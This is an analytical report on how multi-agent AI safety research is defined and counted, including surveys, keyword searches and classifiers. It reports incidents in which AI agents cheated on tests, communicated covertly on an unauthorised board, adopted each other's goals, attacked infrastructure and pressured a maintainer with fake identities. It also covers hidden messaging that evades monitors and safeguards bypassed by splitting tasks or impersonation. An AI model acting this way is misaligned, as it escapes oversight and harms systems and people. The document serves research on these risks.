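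Other papers study what happens when an attacker controls some of the agents in a team. Those agents may sway a vote or mislead the agent that makes the final decision. Agreement among honest agents can also be weaker evidence than it seems, because agents that share a model or a source of information tend to make the same mistakes.

Research on covert communication is closest to the usual concerns of AI safety. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe experiments in which language models exchanged hidden messages, without being trained to, while equally capable models watched them. Larger models were better at it. In theory, some hidden messages are statistically impossible to detect, so reading agents' conversations cannot be a complete defence. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues therefore call for designs that limit how much harm undetected coordination could do.

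Researchers also study how agents can establish whom to trust. Many companies let agents use a human employee's account, which makes it hard to tell later which agent did what. Existing rules for granting access assume fairly stable identities, but a multi-agent system may create agents and delete them minutes later.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list ten kinds of threat. One is "conflict and social dilemmas", which covers much of what the Cooperative AI Foundation calls multi-agent safety. Under "exploitation", they include a method for influencing how other agents learn, which earned more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma than mutual cooperation would have. Meulemans and colleagues presented a related idea as a way to achieve cooperation, so similar research can be classed as either exploitation or cooperation.

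Some attacks on a group of agents don't depend on interaction between them. Yang and colleagues propose to check this by removing the interaction. Suppose an attack on a team succeeds in 40% of trials. If it succeeds just as often when the agents cannot affect one another, the weakness comes from the individual agents. If the rate falls to 10%, interaction amplified the problem, and if it falls to zero, the problem arose from combining the agents. The test does not work for collusion, which by definition requires at least two agents, so researchers have to compare groups that keep the relationship between the agents.

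This lets researchers measure whether a paper falls under Hammond and colleagues' exclusion of risks that a single AI system could pose. Researchers still have to judge how much amplification is enough for a paper to count.

### The size of the literature

Yang and colleagues' *SoK*, with 197 works, is probably the largest of the recent surveys. They searched major security, AI and language-processing venues, then followed citations in both directions. Of the 197 works, 115 were peer-reviewed or had at least ten citations, and the other 82 were newer works that they used more selectively. To qualify, a system had to contain at least two participants that others could address separately, which excludes a single agent that plans, criticises and checks its own work in stages. But the 197 may include some studies in which interaction made no real difference, because Yang and colleagues allowed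 these as context.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers 116 papers, of which 26 are about attacks on multi-agent systems and their wider ecosystems, and another 16 are about governance and alignment. The figure of 26 is lower than Yang and colleagues' 197 partly because this survey puts defences and benchmarks in separate groups, while their total includes both. The citation rules also differ. The survey required at least 20 citations for preprints up to the end of 2024, unless they appeared at a leading venue, so a 2024 preprint with 12 citations would fail this test but qualify for Yang and colleagues' main set.

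The surveys also draw their own line between security and safety. *A Systematic Survey* and *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) both leave out papers on language model safety that do not involve agents, and the second also leaves out agents not based on language models. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025) leaves out earlier multi-agent research when choosing related surveys, on the grounds that those agents were too different. A MARL paper on hostile teammates could therefore be missing from these surveys as well as from a count of papers labelled as safety.

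A keyword search for "agent" and "security" would return many papers on agents that do security work, such as finding flaws in software, alongside papers on protecting agents from attack. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reviews 100 papers of the first kind. Some of the systems it covers contain several agents, but the researchers are mostly trying to make them better at a job.

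All these figures cover only papers that survey authors selected, so none measures the whole literature. They suggest that the multi-agent security literature is large compared with the 45 multi-agent safety papers in the LessWrong count, although that count covered only three conferences and *SoK* includes preprints.

### Three incidents and how people classified them

In a 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson treats three recent incidents as multi-agent safety failures. The organisations involved also described them in other ways, and their reports support Anderson's reading more strongly for some incidents than for others.

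The best example of the overlap between security and safety is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it as a security incident on July 16, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack to actions that no human directed. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards, and many were trying to cheat on tasks that seemed impossible. According to Cybersecurity Dive, an independent review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

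OpenAI lists four patterns of misalignment behind the incident: cheating to gain reward, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The last two require more than one agent. OpenAI's technical report covers the lessons for security and for alignment in separate chapters. Follow-up research on isolating agents could therefore be labelled as security, while research on why agents adopt each other's goals could be labelled as alignment.

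Interaction clearly contributed, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI believes that sharing discoveries made the agents far more capable than any one of them would have been. Anderson acknowledges that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so some misalignment came before the interaction. Anderson also cites an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as independent agents that processed the same amount of text. Yang and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison, and the result suggests that coordination does not always add much. Anderson expects coordination to matter more in real attacks, where agents can act in parallel before defenders respond.

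Evidence from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is weaker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's model Mythos 5. In the most serious, an agent tried to slip malicious code into open-source software and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

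Anderson's introduction describes agents that "coordinated while pressuring" the maintainer. AISI attributes the pressure to one agent. It describes collaboration as a separate behaviour, in which an agent left public messages for others and later agents reused its accounts. The collaboration is a multi-agent problem by Hammond and colleagues' standard, but a single agent could have deceived the maintainer in much the same way. AISI says it is analysing the incident from both cybersecurity and alignment perspectives.

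The third incident had human attackers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group directed teams of Claude agents, which carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Anthropic's threat intelligence team, which investigates misuse, wrote the report. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of cyberattack methods, lists the operation as a campaign.

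Anderson counts it as multi-agent safety because the attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked harmless, so safeguards applied to individual agents failed. But Anthropic also reports that the attackers deceived Claude by posing as employees of legitimate security firms, a trick that could work on a single agent. Without a test that gave one agent all the tasks, we cannot tell how much the division mattered. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that combining models can defeat safeguards. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite a study in which two models together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either alone.

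### How the five counting rules apply

The table shows how typical papers would fare under the five rules.

| Subject | Label | Stated motivation | Problem addressed | Likely effect on risk | Affiliation or funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions | Mostly out | Mostly in | In if they spread between agents | Probably modest | Depends on the authors |
| Compromised team members | Mostly out | Mostly in | In if they affect other agents | Probably modest | Depends on the authors |
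| Covert communication | Sometimes in | In | In | Probably in | Depends on the authors |
| Identity and trust | Mostly out | Mostly in | In if agents rely on it to deal with each other | Disputed | Depends on the authors |
| Agents that do security work | Out | Mostly out | Mostly out | Disputed | Depends on the authors |

The motivation rule is less selective for agent security papers than for game theory or MARL papers, because security researchers nearly always start with a threat. Which papers it counts depends on whether "harm from AI" includes harm that a person causes by attacking an AI system. If it does, a paper on stopping thieves from extracting a company's data through its agents would qualify.

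As with constrained MARL, most of these papers probably have a modest effect because companies would protect their agents from hackers anyway. Companies have less reason to look for secret cooperation between agents that are doing their jobs well. Identity systems are harder to judge. They would help people hold agents responsible, but Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that they could also help colluding agents authenticate one another.

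Classifying papers by their funding can give odd results. A Schmidt Sciences award for safety science partly supported Lin and colleagues' paper, so the funding rule would count it as safety research even though half of it is about defining security as distinct from safety.

### Counting all, some or none of these papers

Leaving out everything labelled as security is simple and keeps ordinary cybersecurity from inflating the total, but it could also exclude a lot of multi-agent safety research. Collusion, conflict and cascading failure are all security subjects under Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' definition, so whether an experiment on one of them is counted could depend on whether it was written up for a security conference. The count would also miss research on containing groups of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

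Including every agent security paper would capture the work relevant to multi-agent safety, but also many papers on protecting businesses from human attackers. Security papers could easily outnumber the rest. A funder might then conclude that multi-agent safety was well supported, even if very few researchers were studying agents that collude without being told to.

The most useful compromise is to include a security paper if the harm depends on interaction between AI agents, whether a person or an agent intended the harm. This rule includes papers on self-spreading instructions and covert communication but excludes papers on attacks against a single assistant. Using a language model to filter out traditional cybersecurity papers would be easier, but it might also reject relevant papers because they use words like "attack" and "defence".

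The compromise is hard to apply because, as Yang and colleagues note, isolating the effects of interaction is an open challenge. A reader will often have to classify a paper without an experiment that isolates them. Accepting any plausible account of how agents affect each other would give a much larger count than requiring a direct comparison. Whichever standard it uses, a count should list the security papers separately so that readers who define safety more narrowly can subtract them.

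## Counts made by keyword search and citation clusters

Keyword searches exclude most unlabelled papers before anyone reads them. Two studies from 2025 searched for AI safety research with very different keywords. Neither was designed to measure multi-agent safety research, so anyone who uses their totals needs to know how much of that research the searches could have found.

### Three word stems

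For their review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in Web of Science and Scopus, two databases that cover mainly peer-reviewed research. A paper had to satisfy

$$\text{AI term} \;\wedge\; (\text{safe*} \vee \text{robust*} \vee \text{align*}) \;\wedge\; \text{life-cycle term}$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and an asterisk stands for any ending. The AI terms included "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "reinforcement learning". The life-cycle terms covered the design, deployment, operation and removal of AI systems, and included "model", "data", "train" and "system". Few AI abstracts avoid all of those words, so the three stems in the middle did most of the selecting.

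None of the terms refers to more than one agent. A paper on conflict between AI systems therefore appears only if it happens to contain one of the stems, perhaps for unrelated reasons. Economists call a result "robust" if it holds when they change their assumptions, and mechanism designers try to "align" incentives.

The search ended on November 1, 2023, and returned 2,666 papers after deduplication. This is surprisingly few. In early 2022, CSET's map of science already held more than 1.9 million papers in clusters made up mostly of AI research. If only 1% of those contained one of the stems, there would be 19,000 matches. The two databases cover different material from CSET's map, but the search probably also had a restriction that the published query omits, which would make the total hard to reproduce.

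Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then followed citations from 11 influential safety papers and found another 117 papers. This step can find papers that use none of the stems, but only if they have citation links to well-known safety research, which studies of auctions or fisheries rarely have.

They read the titles and abstracts of the resulting 2,783 papers, then the full texts of those that remained, and kept 383, or 14%. To be kept, a paper had to state a need for safe AI and have results that applied to more than one use of AI. The second condition could exclude work on pricing algorithms or self-driving cars even when the authors were clearly worried about harm.

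### Adding papers by laboratory

The same researchers later enlarged the collection without relying on search words. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) added 1,397 papers from 35 organisations and several individual researchers, for a total of 1,780, using the same exclusion criteria as before. The organisations include the Cooperative AI Foundation; the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict involving AI systems; and the Autonomous Agents Research Group, which works on MARL.

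The first review had no category for multi-agent safety, but there are now several. One of the two researchers read each title and abstract and assigned up to three risks from a detailed list. Miscoordination and conflicting goals among agents were each assigned 66 times, social dilemmas and coercion 42 times, and collusion 6 times. Because one paper can have several labels, between 66 and 180 papers deal with at least one of these four risks.

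The new categories account for part of the change, since some of the original 383 papers might have received the same labels if the first review had offered them. But the new sources also brought in work that the old query would probably have missed. *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, by Yao and colleagues, is the researchers' example of conflicting goals, and its title contains none of the three stems.

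Selecting by laboratory, like any affiliation rule, takes in everything a group publishes, including *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2025), which is about helping agents find good joint actions. Someone still has to read such papers and decide whether they concern safety.

### A longer list of narrower terms

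Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied how often safety and ethics researchers work together. To find the two groups, they collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conference venues since 2020. They wrote 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords after reading surveys of each field, and 11,831 papers matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify those papers by title and abstract, and kept the 6,442 whose main topic it classified as safety or ethics.

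Roytburg and Miller sorted the remaining papers by the keywords they had matched:

$$\text{safety score} = \frac{\text{safety matches}}{\text{safety matches} + \text{ethics matches}}$$

A score of 1 made a paper "pure safety" and a score of 0 made it "pure ethics". There were 2,874 pure safety papers and 609 with scores in between, so the number of safety papers is 2,874 without the mixed papers or 3,483 with them. Keyword matches also overrode the language model's classification, so a paper that matched only ethics terms counted as ethics even if the model had classified it as safety.

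The published list contains 81 of the 114 safety keywords. A few, such as "multipolar dynamics", "emergent behavior" and "race to the bottom", could apply to groups of agents. But "multi-agent", "cooperation", "collusion" and "mechanism design" are absent. Some of the 33 unpublished terms might cover multi-agent research, though none of the headings on the list suggests a multi-agent group.

Many of the terms are also narrow. The list includes "AI safety" and "safety evaluation" but neither "safe" nor "safety" alone, so the phrase "safe multi-agent reinforcement learning" doesn't match. But it also includes "testing" and "validation", which appear in papers on almost any topic.

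The choice of venues excluded more of the multi-agent literature. Just over half of the 102,329 papers come from language-processing venues, and the rest come from four general AI conferences and three smaller ones on ethics, fairness and security. AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, and the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation are both missing. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints, partly because many have not been peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same paper twice.

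A language model would then have screened any multi-agent paper that passed the keyword search. Its instructions defined AI safety as the technical problem of making advanced AI systems robust, reliable and true to their intended behaviour, and excluded work on protecting systems from traditional cybersecurity threats. A paper on malicious instructions that spread between agents could be accepted or rejected under this rule, because the attack exploits language models but behaves like a computer virus. The instructions also excluded datasets that made no new contribution to safety or ethics, which might rule out some tests of cooperation.

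The two filters worked very differently from one venue to the next.

| Venue | Papers | Share that matched a keyword | Share of matches that the model kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 14,137 | 7.2% | 76% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 5.8% | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 5.6% | 90% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 12.8% | 53% |
| Language-processing venues | 52,604 | 11.7% | 35% |
| AIES (ethics) | 583 | 96% | 96% |
| FAccT (fairness) | 890 | 95% | 97% |
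| SaTML (security) | 130 | 88% | 97% |

The keywords matched more than twice as large a share of papers at NeurIPS as at ICLR or ICML, although the three conferences publish similar research. The model then rejected nearly half of the matches at NeurIPS but only 2% of those at ICLR. Roytburg and Miller do not explain the difference. Perhaps the keywords matched the NeurIPS records more loosely. After both filters, the shares at the four general conferences are closer together, at 5.1% to 6.7%, which makes the final total somewhat more reassuring.

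### What the validation measured

Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated papers from NeurIPS. The safety keywords found 68 of the 75 safety papers, a recall of 90.7%. The ethics keywords found 60 of the 75 ethics papers, or 80%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, and papers in a safety survey tend to use its vocabulary. The test therefore shows that the keywords find recognised safety papers, which is what a study of the safety community needs, but it gives very little evidence about how well they find work from other fields. Suppose a collection contains 100 labelled and 100 unlabelled safety papers, and a search finds 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. Its recall is 50%, but a test that used only labelled papers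 would give 90%.

The false-positive rates, by contrast, look much too high. Roytburg and Miller report 41.3% for the safety keywords and 56% for the ethics keywords. Even if a tenth of the 15,407 papers from NeurIPS were relevant, a rate of 41.3% would mean that the safety keywords alone wrongly matched about 5,700 of the others. Only 1,970 NeurIPS papers matched either list.

Chance cannot explain such a large gap. A measured rate of 41.3% among 75 unrelated papers is compatible with a true rate of roughly 30% to 53%, well above the 12.8% of all NeurIPS papers that matched. The gap may exist because the test treated ethics papers as errors when they matched a safety keyword. Many would, since "interpretability" and "explainability" are on the safety list. But the same explanation would account for the 56% rate only if practically every safety paper in the test matched an ethics keyword,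 which seems unlikely.

The language model's decisions give a more plausible estimate. The model rejected 932 of the 1,970 NeurIPS matches and kept 1,038. If all these decisions were right and the keywords missed no relevant papers, the keywords wrongly matched 932 of 14,369 irrelevant papers, or 6.5%. That rate is still high enough to justify a second filter.

Roytburg and Miller checked the second filter by judging 120 of its decisions themselves. They agreed closely with each other and with the model. However, all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check gave no information about papers the keywords had missed. An analyst can correct a total for known error rates, but neither test gives a rate that would apply to unlabelled multi-agent papers.

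### Six papers run through both searches

The table applies the two sets of words to the titles and abstracts of six papers, ignoring dates and places of publication. Four appeared in earlier sections: Leibo and colleagues' *Melting Pot*, Gu and colleagues' work on constrained MARL, Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment, and Lee and Tiwari's study of self-spreading prompt injections. The fifth is *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), in which Stastny, Riché and colleagues examine why learning agents fail to cooperate when they disagree about what a fair deal would be. The last, Liu and Liu's *JointPPO* (2024), is about improving a team's performance and should not count as safety research.

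| Paper | Field | Three stems in *AI Safety for Everyone* | Published keywords in *Mind the Gap!* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | MARL, social dilemmas | No match | No match |
| Gu and colleagues | MARL, constrained | "safe" | "testing" |
| Stastny and colleagues | MARL, bargaining | "robustness" | No match |
| Calvano and colleagues | Game theory | "robust" | No match |
| Lee and Tiwari | Agent security | "safety" | "prompt injection" |
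| Liu and Liu | MARL, team performance | No match | No match |

The stems match four of the five relevant papers, but one match is accidental. Calvano and colleagues call their finding "robust" to changes in costs, demand and the number of sellers, which has nothing to do with the safety of the algorithms. The search would have missed the paper if they had written "holds under" instead. Stastny and colleagues use the word in a sense closer to safety, to describe agents that keep cooperating in different circumstances.

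The longer list matches only two of the five papers. Lee and Tiwari's paper matches because of its subject. Gu and colleagues' paper matches because they complain in the abstract that researchers lacked a shared testing environment, although they also mention safety there several times.

Both searches miss *Melting Pot*. It appeared at ICML in 2021, so it was in Roytburg and Miller's collection, and it was left out of their count only because of its vocabulary.

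A paper that matches the search must still pass screening. Readers who followed Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's criteria would probably have dropped the pricing experiment because its results concern one application.

Six chosen papers cannot be used to estimate recall, but they can help improve a query. The terms "social dilemma*", "mixed-motive" and "collu*" would find the Leibo, Stastny and Calvano papers without returning *JointPPO*. Adding "multi-agent" would find Gu and colleagues' paper for the right reason, but it would also return *JointPPO* and most of the MARL literature. The narrower terms need to be combined with an AI term, because psychologists study social dilemmas among people and economists study cartels run by people. Even then, the query could miss papers whose authors avoid the word "collusion", as Bichler and colleagues do.

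### Searching the citation map

Citation clusters can group related papers that use different vocabulary, but Toner and Acharya still needed keywords to choose their clusters. They took the keywords from three documents that summarise safety research, leaving out any that were too common to be useful, such as "distributional shift". Their list for robustness included "adversarial example" and "safe exploration", and their list for reward learning included "imitation learning" and "human feedback". They also searched for a few general terms, such as "AI alignment".

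They narrowed the map in three steps. They first listed the 42 clusters in which at least half of the papers were about AI and at least 5% contained a keyword. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and discarded every cluster in which they estimated that less than 40% of the papers were relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers, less than 1% of the papers in all the clusters made up mostly of AI research.

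The method's main strength is the low threshold in its first step. If one paper in twenty in a cluster uses a familiar safety term, the analyst also sees the other nineteen, which may include papers that no keyword search would find.

The drawback of counting by cluster is that either all of a cluster's papers count or none do. Toner and Acharya's estimates of the share of relevant papers range from 62% to 96% across the eight clusters, which implies that about 12,700 of the 15,197 papers were relevant and about 2,500 were not. The five clusters they discarded in the last step contained about 530 relevant papers. On these figures, wrongly included papers outnumber known omissions by nearly five to one. But the estimates are rough, and for one cluster the brief gives 81% in one place and 56% in another.

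The unknown omissions matter more for multi-agent research. Toner and Acharya looked only for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, and none of their keywords covers interaction between AI systems. They acknowledge that some relevant work on reward learning is probably in clusters of ordinary reinforcement learning research, which they did not count. Studies of social dilemmas that use MARL methods could easily be in those clusters too.

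The method would work with multi-agent keywords. A search for "social dilemma" and "collusion" could lead to clusters that contain much useful work under other names. But the requirement that half of a cluster's papers be about AI could exclude research on pricing algorithms, because economists and lawyers often cite it alongside older work on human cartels. An analyst would have to relax the requirement, then remove the papers on human cartels by hand.

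Cluster counts are also hard to repeat. CSET updates its map as new papers cite old ones, and a major update in August 2021 dissolved all eight clusters before Toner and Acharya published. They listed the closest replacement for each cluster.

### "Directly and proximately related"

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts safety papers across the whole AI literature, so its definition affects more papers than any of these searches do. ETO counts a paper as safety research if its main subject is "directly and proximately related" to making AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real use. An article on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but one that argues for utilitarian ethics probably would not. Papers on general improvements in accuracy don't count, even though a more accurate system may be safer.

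Side effects must also follow directly from what a deployed AI system does. ETO gives an example of an effect that is too remote, in which large-scale use of AI eventually destabilises some types of government.

Some multi-agent research clearly fits ETO's definition, such as work on collisions between delivery robots, where the robots' actions directly cause the harm. Cascading failure is harder to classify. Suppose one agent makes a small error, nine others pass it on, and a bank's customer loses money. The loss is a direct effect of the ten agents if they count as one system, but an indirect effect of the first agent if each counts separately. ETO's definition could support either reading.

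A paper on preventing collusion between pricing algorithms could qualify as safety research under ETO's definition, even though a company may want its algorithm to keep prices high. ETO assumes, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that nobody intends an AI system to do things a reasonable outsider would condemn. High prices caused by collusion would then count as a side effect rather than an intended function.

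Other guidelines make it harder for papers from neighbouring fields to qualify. Papers that stress better benchmark results or mainly reframe a problem are less likely to count. Research agendas ordinarily do not count, which would exclude *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. A theorem about equilibria would usually be too remote from any deployed system to qualify.

ETO's staff could apply these rules to only a few thousand articles, so ETO trained a classifier to label the rest. ETO combined the 2,806 articles that its staff had labelled with 15,000 unlabelled ones on AI. It used 15% of this collection to write 83 simple rules for guessing whether an article is about safety. A rule might label an article as safety if its abstract contains a particular phrase. Software combined the guesses into provisional labels for another 70% of the articles, and ETO trained the classifier on those. It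 used the remaining 15% for testing.

Of the 83 rules, 69 depend on words, text patterns or dates, and the other 14 depend on groups of articles with similar wording. The classifier can combine these clues in ways a keyword query cannot, but it learned largely from vocabulary that ETO's team had associated with safety.

The team probably had few multi-agent examples to work from. The part of the collection used for writing rules contained about 2,700 articles. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that 45 of 55,794 papers were about multi-agent safety, and at that rate the 2,700 articles would include about two. The true number may have been higher, because ETO deliberately gathered some articles from safety conferences, but hardly enough to develop and test a rule about collusion. The reported recall of 79.8% is an average over all safety topics, and recall for multi-agent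 papers could be much lower.

An article can count as AI safety only if a separate classifier also identifies it as AI research. ETO trained that classifier on the subject labels that authors and editors give to preprints. A paper about pricing algorithms that reads like economics might be excluded.

### The latest share and where multi-agent systems went

ETO's figures for 2019 to 2024 imply that safety makes up about 3% of AI research. Its page on AI as a whole lists 459,932 articles by authors at Chinese organisations, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.8 million articles worldwide. Its page on AI safety implies about 56,000.

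This is higher than the 2% that ETO reported for 2018 to 2023, but only part of the difference may be real growth. In the earlier data, roughly 13,500 safety articles had American authors (30% of about 45,000). The newer data include only 11,829. The total should have risen, because the period moved forward by a year and annual American output was rising, so ETO's records or methods must have changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' affiliations and a wider classification of research fields.

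The same update introduced a topic called "autonomy", which covers self-driving technology along with "collaborative and multi-agent systems". It contains about 23,000 articles from 2019 to 2024. ETO also added pages on adversarial machine learning and on AI in cybersecurity. Someone looking for multi-agent safety in these statistics would therefore have to search at least three topics besides AI safety. Adding the totals could count the same article more than once, because ETO allows an article to fall under several subjects.

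The articles that fall under both autonomy and AI safety would be a good starting point for a multi-agent count. But many would be about single vehicles, and anyone doing the count would still have to look elsewhere for research on auctions and prices.

### How much the method changes the size of a field

Researchers who measure other fields have the same difficulty. In nanotechnology, a search for "nano*" also finds papers that measure time in nanoseconds and papers on sodium nitrate (NaNO₃). Excluding those terms removes irrelevant papers, but the search still misses work on very small structures that never uses the prefix.

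Even the size of AI research as a whole is unsettled. Schoeberl and colleagues compared four methods, which often gave different results. For English text, they recommended a classifier trained on expert labels because it did much better than the alternatives in most of their tests. For Chinese publications, they suggested adding a keyword search. An analyst who followed this advice would draw the field's boundary differently in English and Chinese.

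The safety counts vary even more. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's 383 papers and ETO's roughly 56,000 differ by a factor of almost 150. Different dates and sources explain some of the gap, and so do the counts' different purposes. A review in which people read every paper has to be small, while a statistical service can accept thousands of errors if the trends are roughly right.

Similar totals can be misleading too. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco's search for research on trustworthy AI. They took their keywords from guidance by NIST, the American standards agency, and chose clusters in which at least 25% of articles matched. The 18 clusters they chose contained 29,858 articles from the previous five years, nearly twice Toner and Acharya's total from eight clusters. ETO's classifier found almost the same number of safety articles, about 30,000, over a similar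 period.

The two methods give similar totals but differ in the subjects they cover. Privacy was among the most common topics in the 18 clusters, but ETO's definition of safety excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. Many of the 29,858 articles must therefore be missing from the 30,000.

Neither total is very informative about multi-agent work. The notable clusters of safety research that ETO picked out in *The state of global AI safety research* covered data poisoning, fairness, explainability, gender bias and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Research on interactions between AI systems may be scattered across many clusters, with too few papers in any one to stand out.

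## Counts made by sorting papers into categories

Three studies have given multi-agent safety its own category, and they found 0, 45 and 19 papers on it. All three put each paper in only one category, which lowers the count for any subject that overlaps with others. The two larger studies also counted a paper as multi-agent safety only if it first qualified as AI safety, so their counts probably leave out most papers not labelled as safety.

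### Papers from three AI companies

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024 into 11 categories. Human feedback had the most papers, with 31, followed by mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 19. Multi-agent safety had none, and neither did controlling untrusted AIs, which means limiting the harm that a misaligned model can do.

Their definition of multi-agent safety covers risks from interactions between AI systems, including failures to cooperate, collusion, and harmful effects that no system was aiming for. This is broad enough to include most research on conflict and collusion. Their example is the 2010 "flash crash", when interactions between trading algorithms helped to briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market.

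The category was empty mainly because of how they gathered the papers. They checked the companies' websites for links to research, and they searched a preprint server for papers with a safety term in the title and a first author at one of the companies. "Melting Pot 2.0" had no such term in its title. Other relevant papers had a DeepMind co-author but a first author from elsewhere, or DeepMind's website did not link to them. The original "Melting Pot" paper came out in 2021, before the period the count covered.

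Counting only the papers an organization led can exclude many that its researchers contributed to. In the LessWrong count of conference papers, Google DeepMind researchers co-authored 107 safety papers, but DeepMind led only 42 of them. Counting only those 42 would leave out about 60% of the 107.

The search also missed papers on other subjects. In an online discussion, a reader reported that the study left out about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability from the same period. Delaney and colleagues replied that most of the missing papers had not come up in either search, and that adding them would treat the three companies inconsistently. An earlier version of the study had also left out relevant papers because of errors in the team's code. Interpretability still had 19 papers despite these omissions, but similar omissions could easily leave a small category with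 none.

The single-category rule may have excluded other papers from the multi-agent count. In the same discussion, the team explained that they had put a paper on prover-verifier games in the human feedback category. In these games, one model learns to write solutions that another model can check. The choice is reasonable because the aim is to make a model's answers easier to verify, but a study that allowed two labels might also have recorded the interaction between the models.

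Even a complete search might have found nothing. In the LessWrong count, 1.93% of safety papers were about multi-agent safety. If the same were true of company research, the chance that 80 papers picked at random would include none is

$$(1 - 0.0193)^{80} \approx 0.21$$

or about one in five. The zero is therefore weak evidence that companies paid less attention to the subject than other researchers did.

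Delaney and colleagues did not read it that way either, noting that DeepMind had a team working on game theory and multi-agent research, and that senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind sat on the Cooperative AI Foundation's board. They still expected slow progress, because it is hard to know who is to blame when several companies' systems interact badly. Companies might also need to test their systems together, which could raise antitrust concerns. On the other hand, agents that cooperate well are more useful to customers.

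Google DeepMind has since done more work that is easy to recognise as multi-agent safety. It helped to fund the $10 million call in 2026, and its researchers led "Distributional AGI Safety" and "Virtual Agent Economies", which both appear in Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Both papers have the same lead author, Nenad Tomašev, but a new search of titles for safety terms would probably find only the first.

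### Every paper at three conferences

The LessWrong count avoided these search problems by starting with every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 on. The language model sorted the papers into four classes: AI safety; ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; and general capabilities. It then assigned each of the 2,328 safety papers to one of 17 subjects. Multi-agent safety came ninth with 45 papers, just behind monitoring with 53 and far behind interpretability with 657.

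The model chose among the 17 subjects only after it had classed a paper as AI safety, a class the team intended for research on frontier models and misalignment. A paper on conflict between learning agents could therefore be counted as multi-agent safety research only if the model had first classed it as safety. *Melting Pot* was in the collection, but its abstract does not mention safety, so a model following these steps could easily class it as general capabilities. The 45 papers cover multi-agent work within recognised safety research, which is a much smaller category than safety-relevant work within multi-agent research.

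The team also had the model score each safety paper on a seven-point scale for how directly it dealt with safety. They wanted to score relevance to existential risk as well, but found that language models judged this poorly and that even people sometimes gave contradictory answers. Anyone applying the effect rule to thousands of papers would face the same difficulty.

The affiliation rule would now leave out most of the papers that a language model classified as safety research. In a separate part of the project, the team searched the full text of these papers for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked each match. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed connection. The share has fallen as the field has grown, from 5 of 9 papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. The team estimated that they had missed about 10% of affiliations,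 but correcting for that would not change the results much.

### Two rounds of sorting at ten venues

Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro used a similar method in *Whose Safety?*, which examines how research on AI safety and AI ethics deals with racism against Black people. Their figure for multi-agent safety comes from a table of 19 safety subjects. They collected 69,344 papers from 2020 to 2025 from four conferences on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on ethics and society, and analysed the 69,290 with usable abstracts. They left out workshops and the tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where a new set of cooperation tests might well appear.

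Silva and Oduro define AI safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems to guard against dangers such as misalignment, misuse and loss of control. They chose this narrow definition because it resembles the one AI companies use to decide which risks require action. Their definition would probably exclude most experiments with small learning agents, regardless of what they show about conflict.

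In the first round, a language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes much like those in the LessWrong count. Its instructions were to choose safety or ethics when unsure, because the second round could remove papers but not restore them. The model classed 3,172 papers as safety.

In the second round, a related model was given about 4,100 words of instructions and scored how central the safety concern was to each paper. A paper scored 1 if safety was a side note, 2 if it was one of several equal goals and 3 if it was the main goal. Silva and Oduro call this the motivation gate. They removed every paper that scored 1, which left 2,182 safety papers, 69% of those that entered the second round. The model classified 19 of them as having multi-agent safety as their main subject.

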